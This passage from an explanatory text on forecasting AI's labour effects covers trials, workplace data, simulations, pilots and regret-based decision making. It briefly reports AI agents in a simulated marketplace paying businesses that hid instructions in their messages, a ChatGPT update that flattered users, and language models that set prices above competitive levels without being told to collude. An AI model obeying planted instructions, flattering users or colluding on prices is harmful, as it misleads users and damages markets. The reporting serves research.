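Forecasters who give probabilities should assign them to outcomes, such as unemployment above 10 percent in 2030, and ask how many different paths could lead there. It also helps to write two stories of equal length that start with the same AI system, one ending in high unemployment and the other in low, because the writer has to find the step where they diverge. An even number of scenarios makes it harder for readers to assume that the middle one is the forecast.

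## Testing interactions with trials, pilots and simulations

Before millions of people rely on an AI system, a forecaster can often test the step at which two scenarios diverge with a few hundred people, such as whether lawyers who draft faster also finish cases faster. The most reliable method is a *randomised trial*, in which researchers decide by chance who may use the AI and then compare the two groups' results. Eager adopters are unlikely to all end up in the same group, so a large difference probably comes from the AI.

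### Trials of programmers and novice biologists

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. The programmers chose 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

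| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Screen recordings suggest how it arose. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for output and check it, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little to what they knew. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners or new projects. More generally, people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys that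 ask them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and newer tools. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. They took the new programmers an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. The average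 saving is 24 percent, but if the programmer holds back those two, the trial will measure 10 percent.

This problem will grow as people come to depend on AI, since fewer of them will join a trial that may randomly assign them to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which the researchers set all the tasks. Programmers could then no longer hold back the tasks where AI helps most, but the set tasks may not resemble their real work.

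Biology is difficult to test for a different reason, which is that the outcome that worries governments is rare. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most of those tests only asked a model questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models.

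Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

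The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. It gives good evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but little evidence about a moderate one. To measure moderate effects, a government could track how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues also did. They found that people with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

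### From faster coding to finished software

Trials usually measure a single task. Workplace records can show what happens to the extra output, although AI use in them is not randomly assigned. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output meant the number of *pull requests* per engineer that made it into the company's software. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews.

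The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Not all of that increase came from AI, so the researchers estimated AI's share using a *difference-in-differences* method. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 24 in the same months, the method attributes 6 of the extra 10 to AI. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither is clearly different from zero.

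The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review replaced the lost human review. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

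*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern across 224 organisations with public AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific contributors more than a general change.

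Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the process. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output, compared with no AI tools |
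|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

A forecaster who saw only the commits would have predicted a 180 percent increase in software, but releases rose by only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has increased to varying degrees since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

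Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. Their estimates fit an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that finished software depends equally on code and on human effort, and measure both relative to their levels before AI. Then

> finished software = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

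where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If effort stays at 1 and code rises to 2.8, finished software rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. As under Amdahl's law, extending AI to reviewing, testing and releasing would help far more.

The release figure may be too low. The researchers measured each developer's change relative to an earlier average, so they had to leave out developers who had released nothing before, including any who used AI to release their first program. The commit figure may be too high, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to work harder. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent increase in commits. That is well below the effect of the AI agents. The estimate for autocomplete also agrees with earlier randomised trials.

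The two studies differ over why the gains grow with time. He and colleagues find that output rises as developers use AI more over time, but they can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models being released. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth to better models, because early users' output jumped after a new model appeared. The cause matters for forecasts because a firm that adopts next year would benefit from better models at once but might need nine months to benefit from practice.

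### Why a trial can miss what happens when everyone has AI

Most trials assume that giving AI to one person doesn't change anyone else's result. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. Interference probably occurred at the company with the doubling target. If developers without AI spent more hours reviewing their colleagues' pull requests, they had less time to write their own, and the comparison made AI look better than it was.

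Competition makes interference severe. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10 percent chance. A researcher gives five of them an AI system that improves their applications, and their chance doubles to 20 percent. If all 100 had the system, there would still be only 10 jobs, and each applicant's chance would again be 10 percent. A forecaster who extrapolated from the trial would wrongly conclude that AI could double everyone's chances.

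The table adds the cases in between, assuming that the system gives an applicant the same advantage over each rival who lacks it.

| Applicants with AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Gap that a trial would measure | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 10.5 points | 10% |
| 50 | 13.6% | 6.4% | 7.1 points | 10% |
| 95 | 10.3% | 4.9% | 5.4 points | 10% |
| 100 | 10.0% | | | 10% |

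When 95 applicants have the system, they are hardly better off than before it existed, but the five without it are half as likely to get a job. Each person therefore has a good reason to adopt the system, even though it doesn't help applicants as a group. Their average chance of getting a job would rise only if the system led employers to create more jobs, for instance because they found better candidates. A trial among applicants to existing jobs can't test whether that would happen.

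People in the two groups of a real trial sometimes compete with each other. In one of the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), researchers randomised applicants within the same job posting, which makes the groups easy to compare, but a job that goes to someone in one group is no longer open to anyone in the other. Interference, where one participant's treatment affects another's outcome, can also arise without competition. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that it occurs when judges receive computer predictions about some defendants and become more or less responsive to the predictions over time, because one defendant's case then affects how the judge treats the next.

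Researchers often defend the assumption on the grounds that few people received the treatment. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) describes an Italian study of temporary work that used this defence because the treated share was about 0.6 percent in Tuscany and 0.2 percent in Sicily. The defence is weaker than it looks even when few people are treated, since in the example above five applicants in a hundred take half a job from the others. It is no use for predicting the effects of a technology that most people will have.

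A *two-stage* trial can detect interference. In the best-known example, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested a French programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers to be helped (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose which people would get the help. They could then check whether the programme merely moved jobs from one person to another by comparing jobseekers without help in areas where many others had it with those in areas where nobody did. After eight months, jobseekers with help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain was temporary and came partly at the expense of those without help, especially where jobs were scarce, and the net benefit was very small.

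A labour ministry could do the same with retraining for dismissed customer-service agents by varying the share who get it from town to town. This would show whether retrained agents displace other jobseekers in the same town. It wouldn't reveal effects that cross town boundaries, such as a fall in wages across the country or a national retailer moving its call centre.

### Simulated people, markets and crises

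Nobody can run a trial in which a whole country adopts an AI system that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can simulate one. In an *agent-based model*, a programmer writes rules for many simulated people or firms, lets them interact, and observes the combined result. *Occupational mobility and automation* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2021) simulated workers who lose their jobs to automation and look for new ones. The workers could move only along routes that real workers had taken between occupations. Two occupations that lose the same share of jobs can therefore have very different unemployment rates if workers in one have many more routes out. A formula for a single occupation, like the one for the lawyers, leaves this out. But the model can't include routes that nobody has taken before, and its results depend on rules that the researchers chose.

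Some researchers now simulate people with language models instead of rules. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The models matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the researchers rated the models 85 percent (69 / 81) as accurate as the participants themselves.

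That result is impressive, but it concerns opinions people already hold, and a forecaster wants to know how people will react to something new. In a 2024 study of 70 survey experiments, Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions of how Americans would respond to different messages correlated strongly with the real responses, though GPT-4 tended to overstate the size of the effects. Survey answers are also easier to predict than behaviour, because people don't have to act on them. A simulated call-centre worker can say she would accept retraining in another town without having to find a school there for her children.

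Markets are a harder test. In a classic experiment, people trade an asset whose true value they can calculate, and they regularly bid the price far above that value before it crashes. In 2025 Thomas Henning and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as traders. The models mostly kept the price near the true value and differed less from one another than people do. A regulator who had used these models to study human investors would have concluded that bubbles are rare.

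Simulation is more convincing when the real participants will also be AI agents, because researchers can test the same models that people will use. Microsoft researchers did this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In their main experiments, 100 AI assistants shopped for customers and 300 AI agents represented businesses such as restaurants. Each assistant received a request, searched for businesses, negotiated with them in ordinary language and paid for an order. The researchers had set what each customer wanted and how much that customer valued each order, so they could calculate how close the market came to the best possible result.

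The best models came close when the search showed them the right businesses. They did worse with more businesses to choose from, and all of them strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Some models also sent all their payments to businesses that hid instructions in their messages, while others resisted. If assistants like these became common, businesses would have good reason to compete on speed instead of price or quality.

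We can't tell from the experiment how large this effect would be in a real market, because the businesses didn't learn from one day to the next and a developer could correct the preference for first offers with one update. Small choices by the experimenter can also affect the results. When Sara Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in a simulated market in 2024, the models arrived at prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Researchers should therefore repeat these experiments with several models and several wordings, and report how much the results vary.

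In *tabletop exercises*, officials or experts play governments and companies, and respond to a simulated crisis and to one another. *Intelligence Rising* is one such game about AI development. A 2024 report by its organisers covers 43 sessions held over four years. Races between players often destabilised the game, and agreements were hard to keep. But the organisers wrote the rules and the players were a self-selected group, so the sessions can't show how often real governments would behave this way.

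Some evidence suggests that role-playing improves predictions. In the early 2000s, Kesten Green had groups act out the parties to real conflicts whose outcomes they didn't know. The groups predicted the decision correctly more than 60 percent of the time, about twice as often as people who only read the description and guessed. The conflicts, which included industrial disputes and a takeover battle, had a few parties and a short list of possible outcomes. Organisers of a role-play about an AI crisis would do best to keep the question just as narrow, for example whether a hospital regulator would suspend a faulty system or let doctors decide.

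### Pilots, staged release and regulatory sandboxes

A pilot puts a system among real people, who may do things that researchers didn't think to simulate. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts and asked for heavy metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. Testing whether Claude could calculate a profit margin wouldn't have predicted these losses, because they came partly from customers who enjoyed haggling with it. Those customers worked for an AI company and knew they were in an experiment, so ordinary shoppers might behave better or worse.

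In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to a small share of users first and extends access if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal common reactions quickly if the developer measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, users found that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI, some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Users' immediate approval was a poor measure because people often like being flattered.

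In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator relaxes some rules for a few firms and supervises them closely. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

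If 250 independent reviews found no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence (the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* for *n* cases). At that rate a million renewals would contain 12,000 serious errors, so the regulator would have to keep checking after the first stage. A sandbox is a good way to learn other things, such as whether pharmacists accept the prescriptions and who deals with complaints. It is less informative about firms that would never volunteer for close supervision, or about patients who, once the system is widely known, learn which answers get them the drug they want.

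Results from all of these methods become outdated as models change. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a Swiss trial that assigned cases between January 2020 and June 2023, and the results appeared more than three years later. The delay matters less than it would for a chatbot, because refugees take years to find work and the authorities can keep using the same matching method. In the biology trial, by contrast, participants received GPT-5 in the sixth of eight weeks, and developers had released even newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results.

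Findings about people and institutions should last longer than findings about a model. The number of jobs in the hiring example doesn't depend on which AI system the applicants use, and a company can't train experienced reviewers as fast as it can install an update. A forecaster should therefore separate the parts of a result that depend on the model from those that depend on people and institutions. For the software company, how much code a developer can produce with AI has to be measured again with each generation of models, but how many pull requests a person can review carefully in a day will change slowly unless the company stops relying on people to review code.

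Repeating a small trial every few months with the same procedure is often more useful than running one large trial, because the differences between rounds show how the AI's effects are changing. But each round needs some people who still work without the AI. An organisation that plans to install a system everywhere could introduce it office by office in a random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. The comparison ends once every office has the system, but nobody has to give up a tool they already depend on.

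Surveys and usage records can fill some of the gaps. METR (2026) calls surveys flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can address questions that are very hard to study otherwise. It also says that records from wide use cover many kinds of task but usually suffer from selection effects. The table shows which kind of question each method can answer.

| Method | Question it can answer | How it most often misleads |
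|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Does this system help these people with this task? | People refuse to work without AI, or rare outcomes need a larger trial |
| Two-stage trial | Do those who get AI gain at others' expense? | It misses effects that cross the boundaries between areas |
| Workplace records | Where does extra output go, and where does it get stuck? | Keen workers adopt first |
| Survey | What do people use AI for, and what do they expect? | People misjudge how much time they save |
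| Agent-based model | What could happen in total if people follow these rules? | The rules are wrong or leave someone out |
| People simulated by language models | Which messages or policies deserve a real trial? | Models react more uniformly or more sensibly than people |
| Simulated market of AI agents | How might these models treat one another? | New models or instructions change the result |
| Tabletop exercise | Which responses has a plan overlooked? | Organisers' rules and choice of players shape the outcome |
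| Staged release | How do real users react in the first days or weeks? | The developer measures approval and misses slow or rare harm |
| Pilot or regulatory sandbox | Can a firm, its customers and its regulator make the system work? | Volunteers under supervision behave unusually well |

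## Choosing actions that hold up under several patterns

The labour ministry must decide on retraining before trials and pilots can show which pattern of job losses is coming. It can look for a plan that would turn out tolerably well under every pattern. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method at RAND for choosing such plans under deep uncertainty, called *robust decision making*, which they describe in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

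An analyst lists the possible actions and uses a computer model to simulate each one in many futures. The analyst looks for futures in which an action fails, revises the action, and tests it again. Decision-makers then compare how the remaining actions perform in different futures. They are looking for a *robust* action, which does acceptably well in many futures even if it is best in none.

### Finding where a plan fails

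The ministry can keep its present programmes (plan A), build a small retraining programme that it can expand at short notice (plan B), or launch a large programme now (plan C). It doesn't control how many of the country's 100,000 customer-service agents lose their jobs over the next two years, or how long they take to find new work. As in the earlier scenarios, the number out of work equals monthly dismissals multiplied by months of searching.

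The ministry must also define failure. Plan B can expand to 20,000 places, so suppose it fails if more than 20,000 agents are out of work at once. An analyst combines six levels of job losses, from 10,000 to 60,000, with six lengths of job search, from 3 to 18 months. Plan B fails in 10 of the 36 combinations.

A real analysis uses far more futures, from hundreds to millions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes one in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a mix of the two. Robalino and Lempert simulated people making decisions about energy, chose 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent all the plausible ones, and concentrated on the five inputs that mattered most. They found the mix could beat a tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technologies improved with scale or people learned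 about them by adopting them.

A list of hundreds of failures is of little use to a minister, so analysts use *scenario discovery* to find a short description of the conditions under which a plan fails. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) explain how to judge such a description in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*. Its *coverage* is the share of all failures that fit the description, and its *density* is the share of futures fitting the description in which the plan fails. The description should also be easy to understand, which usually means it has few conditions.

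| Description of where plan B fails | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30,000 jobs lost and 9 months of searching | 16 | 10 | 100% | 63% |
| At least 40,000 jobs lost and 12 months of searching | 9 | 8 | 80% | 89% |
| At least 50,000 jobs lost and 12 months of searching | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, finds such descriptions by starting with all the futures and repeatedly cutting a thin slice from one edge, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures among those left. Here it would first drop the shortest searches and the smallest job losses, where plan B never fails. Further cuts raise that proportion but eventually remove some failures too, so a person has to decide where to stop.

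The ministry learns that plan B fails when heavy job losses coincide with long searches. It could reserve 30,000 places instead of 20,000, which would reduce the failures from 10 to 4. It could also pay employers to hire former agents. If that shortened every search by a third, the same four failures would remain. The ministry can then compare the costs of the two remedies and decide whether either is worth paying for, given that the original plan already works in 26 futures. Suppose it decides against both and keeps plan B.

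Torres Lahoz and colleagues applied scenario discovery to a proposal to reduce stress in Copenhagen by planting more greenery. In their model, more vegetation generally went with less stress, but the effect was weaker in dense, crowded places and for people with some personality traits, such as extraversion. A planner who looked only at the average effect would have missed these differences when choosing where to plant.

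### Comparing the plans by regret

The ministry condenses the many futures into three so that it can compare all three plans. Under *slow absorption*, firms cut posts mainly by not replacing people who leave. Under *changed tasks with rehiring*, they dismiss agents but soon need many of them back to handle harder complaints and check the AI. Under *rapid displacement*, they dismiss agents quickly and few other employers are hiring. The table gives invented costs in units of $10 million, including extra public spending and agents' lost earnings, with regrets in brackets.

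| Plan | Slow absorption | Changed tasks with rehiring | Rapid displacement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep present programmes | 0 (0) | 10 (0) | 100 (75) | 75 |
| B: build one that can expand | 8 (8) | 12 (2) | 40 (15) | 15 |
| C: launch a large one now | 35 (35) | 28 (18) | 25 (0) | 35 |

*Regret* is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan in the future that occurs:

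> regret = cost of the plan − lowest cost of any plan in the same future

Under rapid displacement, plan C is cheapest at 25 and plan B costs 40, so plan B has a regret of 40 − 25 = 15. Plan B is never the cheapest, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three, so a ministry that wants to minimise its maximum regret would choose it.

Lempert and colleagues also want a plan to hold up when people value outcomes differently. The union may care more about agents' lost earnings than about public spending. Suppose all of plan A's costs are lost earnings. In the three futures, lost earnings make up 0, 4 and 20 of plan B's costs and 0, 3 and 5 of plan C's. If the union weights lost earnings twice as heavily as public spending, the largest regret is 30 for plan B and still 35 for plan C, so the union would also choose plan B. It would switch to plan C only if it weighted lost earnings more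 than about 2.3 times as heavily.

Plan B does well because the ministry can put off an expensive decision until it knows more. Lempert and colleagues think robust plans usually have this feature. In their demonstration, about economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust. The strategy they settled on sets an environmental target but relaxes it if meeting it costs too much.

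### How likely rapid displacement has to be

A large regret may not matter if the future that causes it is very unlikely. The ministry can check this without agreeing on a probability, by working out how likely rapid displacement would have to be for the best choice to change. Let *p* be the probability of rapid displacement. If the ministry holds the probability of changed tasks with rehiring at 25 percent, slow absorption has the remaining 0.75 − *p*, and the expected costs are

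> plan A: 2.5 + 100p
>
> plan B: 9 + 32p
>
> plan C: 33.25 − 10p

Plan B is cheaper than plan A when 68*p* is more than 6.5, that is, when *p* is above about 9.6 percent. Plan C becomes cheaper than plan B only above about 58 percent. If the employers' federation puts the probability of rapid displacement at 12 percent and the union puts it at 50, both should still support plan B, because both estimates fall between those thresholds.

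The break-even point between plans A and B depends on the assumed 25 percent chance of rehiring. It would be 11.8 percent if rehiring had no chance of happening and 7.4 percent if rehiring had a 50 percent chance. If everyone agreed that rapid displacement was at least 12 percent likely, the ministry could therefore choose between the plans without settling how likely rehiring is.

They might not agree. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14 percent. If rapid progress leads to rapid displacement half the time, and nothing else causes it, then *p* is 7 percent and plan A costs slightly less on average, at 9.5 against 11.2. Someone who minimises maximum regret would still choose plan B, paying 1.7 more on average for protection against the worst case. Whether that protection is worth the extra cost depends on how much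 the ministry dislikes very bad outcomes.

Misjudging the probability makes little difference on average when the true value is near the break-even point. At 12 percent, plan B is better by only about 1.7, so an official who wrongly thought the probability was 7 percent would not have chosen a much worse plan. The expected loss from choosing the wrong plan is larger further from that point, and at 30 percent plan B is better by almost 14.

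This calculation assumes that *p* is the same under both plans, but employers may dismiss agents more readily if they know the state will retrain them. When *p* is 10 percent, the expected cost is 12.5 for plan A and 12.2 for plan B. If choosing plan B raised *p* to 12 percent, its expected cost would rise to 12.8 and plan A would be better.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

An official now proposes plan D, which is to give every customer-service agent a new public job at once. It would cost 90 under slow absorption and 80 with rehiring, because most of the agents would have had useful work anyway. Under rapid displacement it would cost nothing overall, because the agents would otherwise have been idle and their new work would pay for itself. Plan D would be cheapest on average only if rapid displacement were more than about 68 percent likely, and nobody at the ministry wants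 the plan because nobody there thinks rapid displacement is that likely.

Including it on the list still lowers the best possible cost under rapid displacement from 25 to 0, which raises every other plan's regret in that future by 25.

| Plan | Slow absorption | Changed tasks with rehiring | Rapid displacement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
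| C | 35 | 18 | 25 | 35 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 0 | 90 |

A ministry that minimises maximum regret would now switch from plan B to plan C, although it has learned nothing new about what either plan would cost or how likely those costs are. Someone who wanted plan C could get the ministry to choose it by adding plan D to the list. The expected costs of plans A, B and C don't change, so anyone who chose between them by expected cost would be unaffected.

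A defender of regret could answer that plan D does provide information, because it shows that the country could avoid the losses from rapid displacement entirely, and a minister who had turned it down would face hard questions afterwards. Lempert and colleagues recommend regret partly because decision-makers want to choose plans that won't look foolish in retrospect. Ministers may well think this way, but that is a weak reason to spend more public money on plan C when everyone agrees that plan D would be a mistake.

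Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using a fixed standard instead. If the ministry treats any cost above 50 as unacceptable, only plans B and C pass in all three futures, and adding or removing plan D doesn't change whether the other plans pass. The ministry can then choose between B and C on other grounds, such as average cost. A fixed standard also handles catastrophes better than regret does. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but every policy would then have a regret of zero.

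The choice now depends on the loss limit the ministry sets. No plan passes in all three futures with a limit of 30, while A and D also pass with a limit of 100. But the ministry can debate the limit before it sees the list of plans, which makes the result harder to manipulate.

Lempert and colleagues don't automatically choose the plan with the lowest maximum regret. They list several faults that the statistician Leonard Savage found in this rule, including that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters and that group members can manipulate it by lying. To address these faults, they keep looking for better plans and tell the decision-makers in which futures, and by which values, the chosen plan does badly.

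### Whether to assign probabilities at all

Some people would still give each future a probability and choose the plan with the best expected result. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle all the probabilities. He says to stay with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". On this view, a minister who refuses to name a probability still acts as if some probability were true. For example, plan A has a better expected result than plan B only if the chance of rapid displacement is less than about one in ten.

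Supporters of robust decision making accept this approach when the risks are well understood. Otherwise, they object, the best plan for one guess may be terrible for other guesses that fit the evidence equally well. If the ministry's best guess were 9 percent, plan A would be slightly cheaper on average, but at 30 percent it would cost 32.5, compared with 18.6 for plan B. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that when plans depend on agreeing on a forecast, people either can't agree on its assumptions and do nothing, or become overconfident and are unprepared when the forecast fails.

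As a position between these two, the ministry could say only that *p* lies between 5 and 30 percent, and choose the plan whose highest expected cost over that range is lowest. That is again plan B, because the expected cost could reach 32.5 under plan A and 32.75 under plan C. A more permissive rule allows any plan that is best for at least one probability in the range. It would rule out plan C but would not settle the choice between A and B.

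Another rule is to pick the plan that is best over the largest part of the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 20 percent. Plan A is best over 48 percent of it and plan B over 52 percent, so the rule favors plan B. But if the ministry divides plan B into two almost identical versions, one with daytime classes and one with evening classes, each may be best over only 26 percent of the range, and the rule then favors plan A. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. They prefer to measure the share of the range over which a plan is good enough. If an expected cost below 20 is acceptable, both versions of plan B are good enough over the whole range, while plan A is good enough only up to 17.5 percent.

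The most serious objection to robustness is that it relies on hidden probabilities. To say that a plan works in "most" futures, an analyst has to count or weigh them, and counting them equally treats them as equally likely. Plan B fails in 10 of the 36 futures, or 28 percent. If the analyst had also tried searches of 21 and 24 months, it would have failed in 18 of 48, or 38 percent. The percentage changes because the analyst tested more futures, not because the labour market changed, so neither figure is the chance that plan B will fail.

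A supporter could weigh different probabilities instead of different futures. Savage's answer was that these probabilities reduce to a single number. An official who thinks the chance of rapid displacement is equally likely to be 5 or 25 percent, for example, should treat it as 15 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this needn't follow if no single probability is correct and the evidence supports only a range. The weights would then describe how much of the range supports a plan, not how likely each number is to be true. But they find the original objection harder to answer when analysts count futures, because only one of those futures will happen. They also note that supporters often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct number exists.

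Minimising maximum regret does not require counting futures, but someone still has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include. A very unlikely future can determine the choice if one plan would do much worse in it than the best alternative. Excluding that future as implausible is a judgement about probability, even if nobody assigns it a number.

Rennels and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a climate policy, using 100 climate-economy models they built from published parts. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon emissions by 2050. The policy with the best average result, with all the models weighted equally, ends them nearly thirty years later. The first policy is more cautious mainly because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced around four times as much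 regret as emitting the same amount too little.

Caution may not explain all of that thirty-year gap, however. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the smallest *average* regret, and it too ends net emissions by 2050. If the futures have equal weights and the units are the same, the plan with the lowest average regret must also have the best average result. For the ministry's first three plans, the average costs are 36.7, 20.0 and 29.3, and the average regrets are 25.0, 8.3 and 17.7. Each plan's average cost is about 11.7 above its average regret, so both measures rank the plans in the same order. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how the researchers measured regret or which policies they compared.

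Neither approach has a record of producing better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that robust decision making is too new to have one, because the choices made with it will take decades to show results. The disagreement matters to the ministry only if people's probability estimates fall on both sides of a break-even point. The ministry should calculate that point first, because it may not need to choose between the two approaches.

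### A future missing from the set

No decision rule can protect the ministry from a future that nobody thought to include. Plan B depends on hiring more instructors quickly. If AI displaces office workers in many occupations at once, every other training programme will compete for the same instructors. Suppose plan B then costs 95 instead of 40, while plans A and C still cost 100 and 25.

Without plan D, the regrets in this fourth future are 75 for plan A, 70 for plan B and 0 for plan C. Plan B's largest regret rises from 15 to 70, and plan C, whose largest regret is 35, becomes the best choice. The earlier calculations were correct, but they all relied on the assumption that the ministry could expand the programme when it needed to. A break-even probability or an expected value calculated from the original three futures would have relied on the same assumption.

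Lempert and colleagues think the greatest danger for their method is considering too narrow a set of futures, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. This is good advice for finding a plan's weaknesses, but it is riskier when someone chooses a plan by minimising maximum regret, because an impossible future can decide the result. The ministry should therefore explore widely, but check that any future that changes its choice is possible before acting on that choice.

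Lempert and colleagues also suggest looking for futures in which a favoured plan does badly. The ministry could ask the people who would carry out plan B how they would make it fail. A head of training might immediately mention the instructors, even if no economist had included them in a model.

### Measures that help under many patterns

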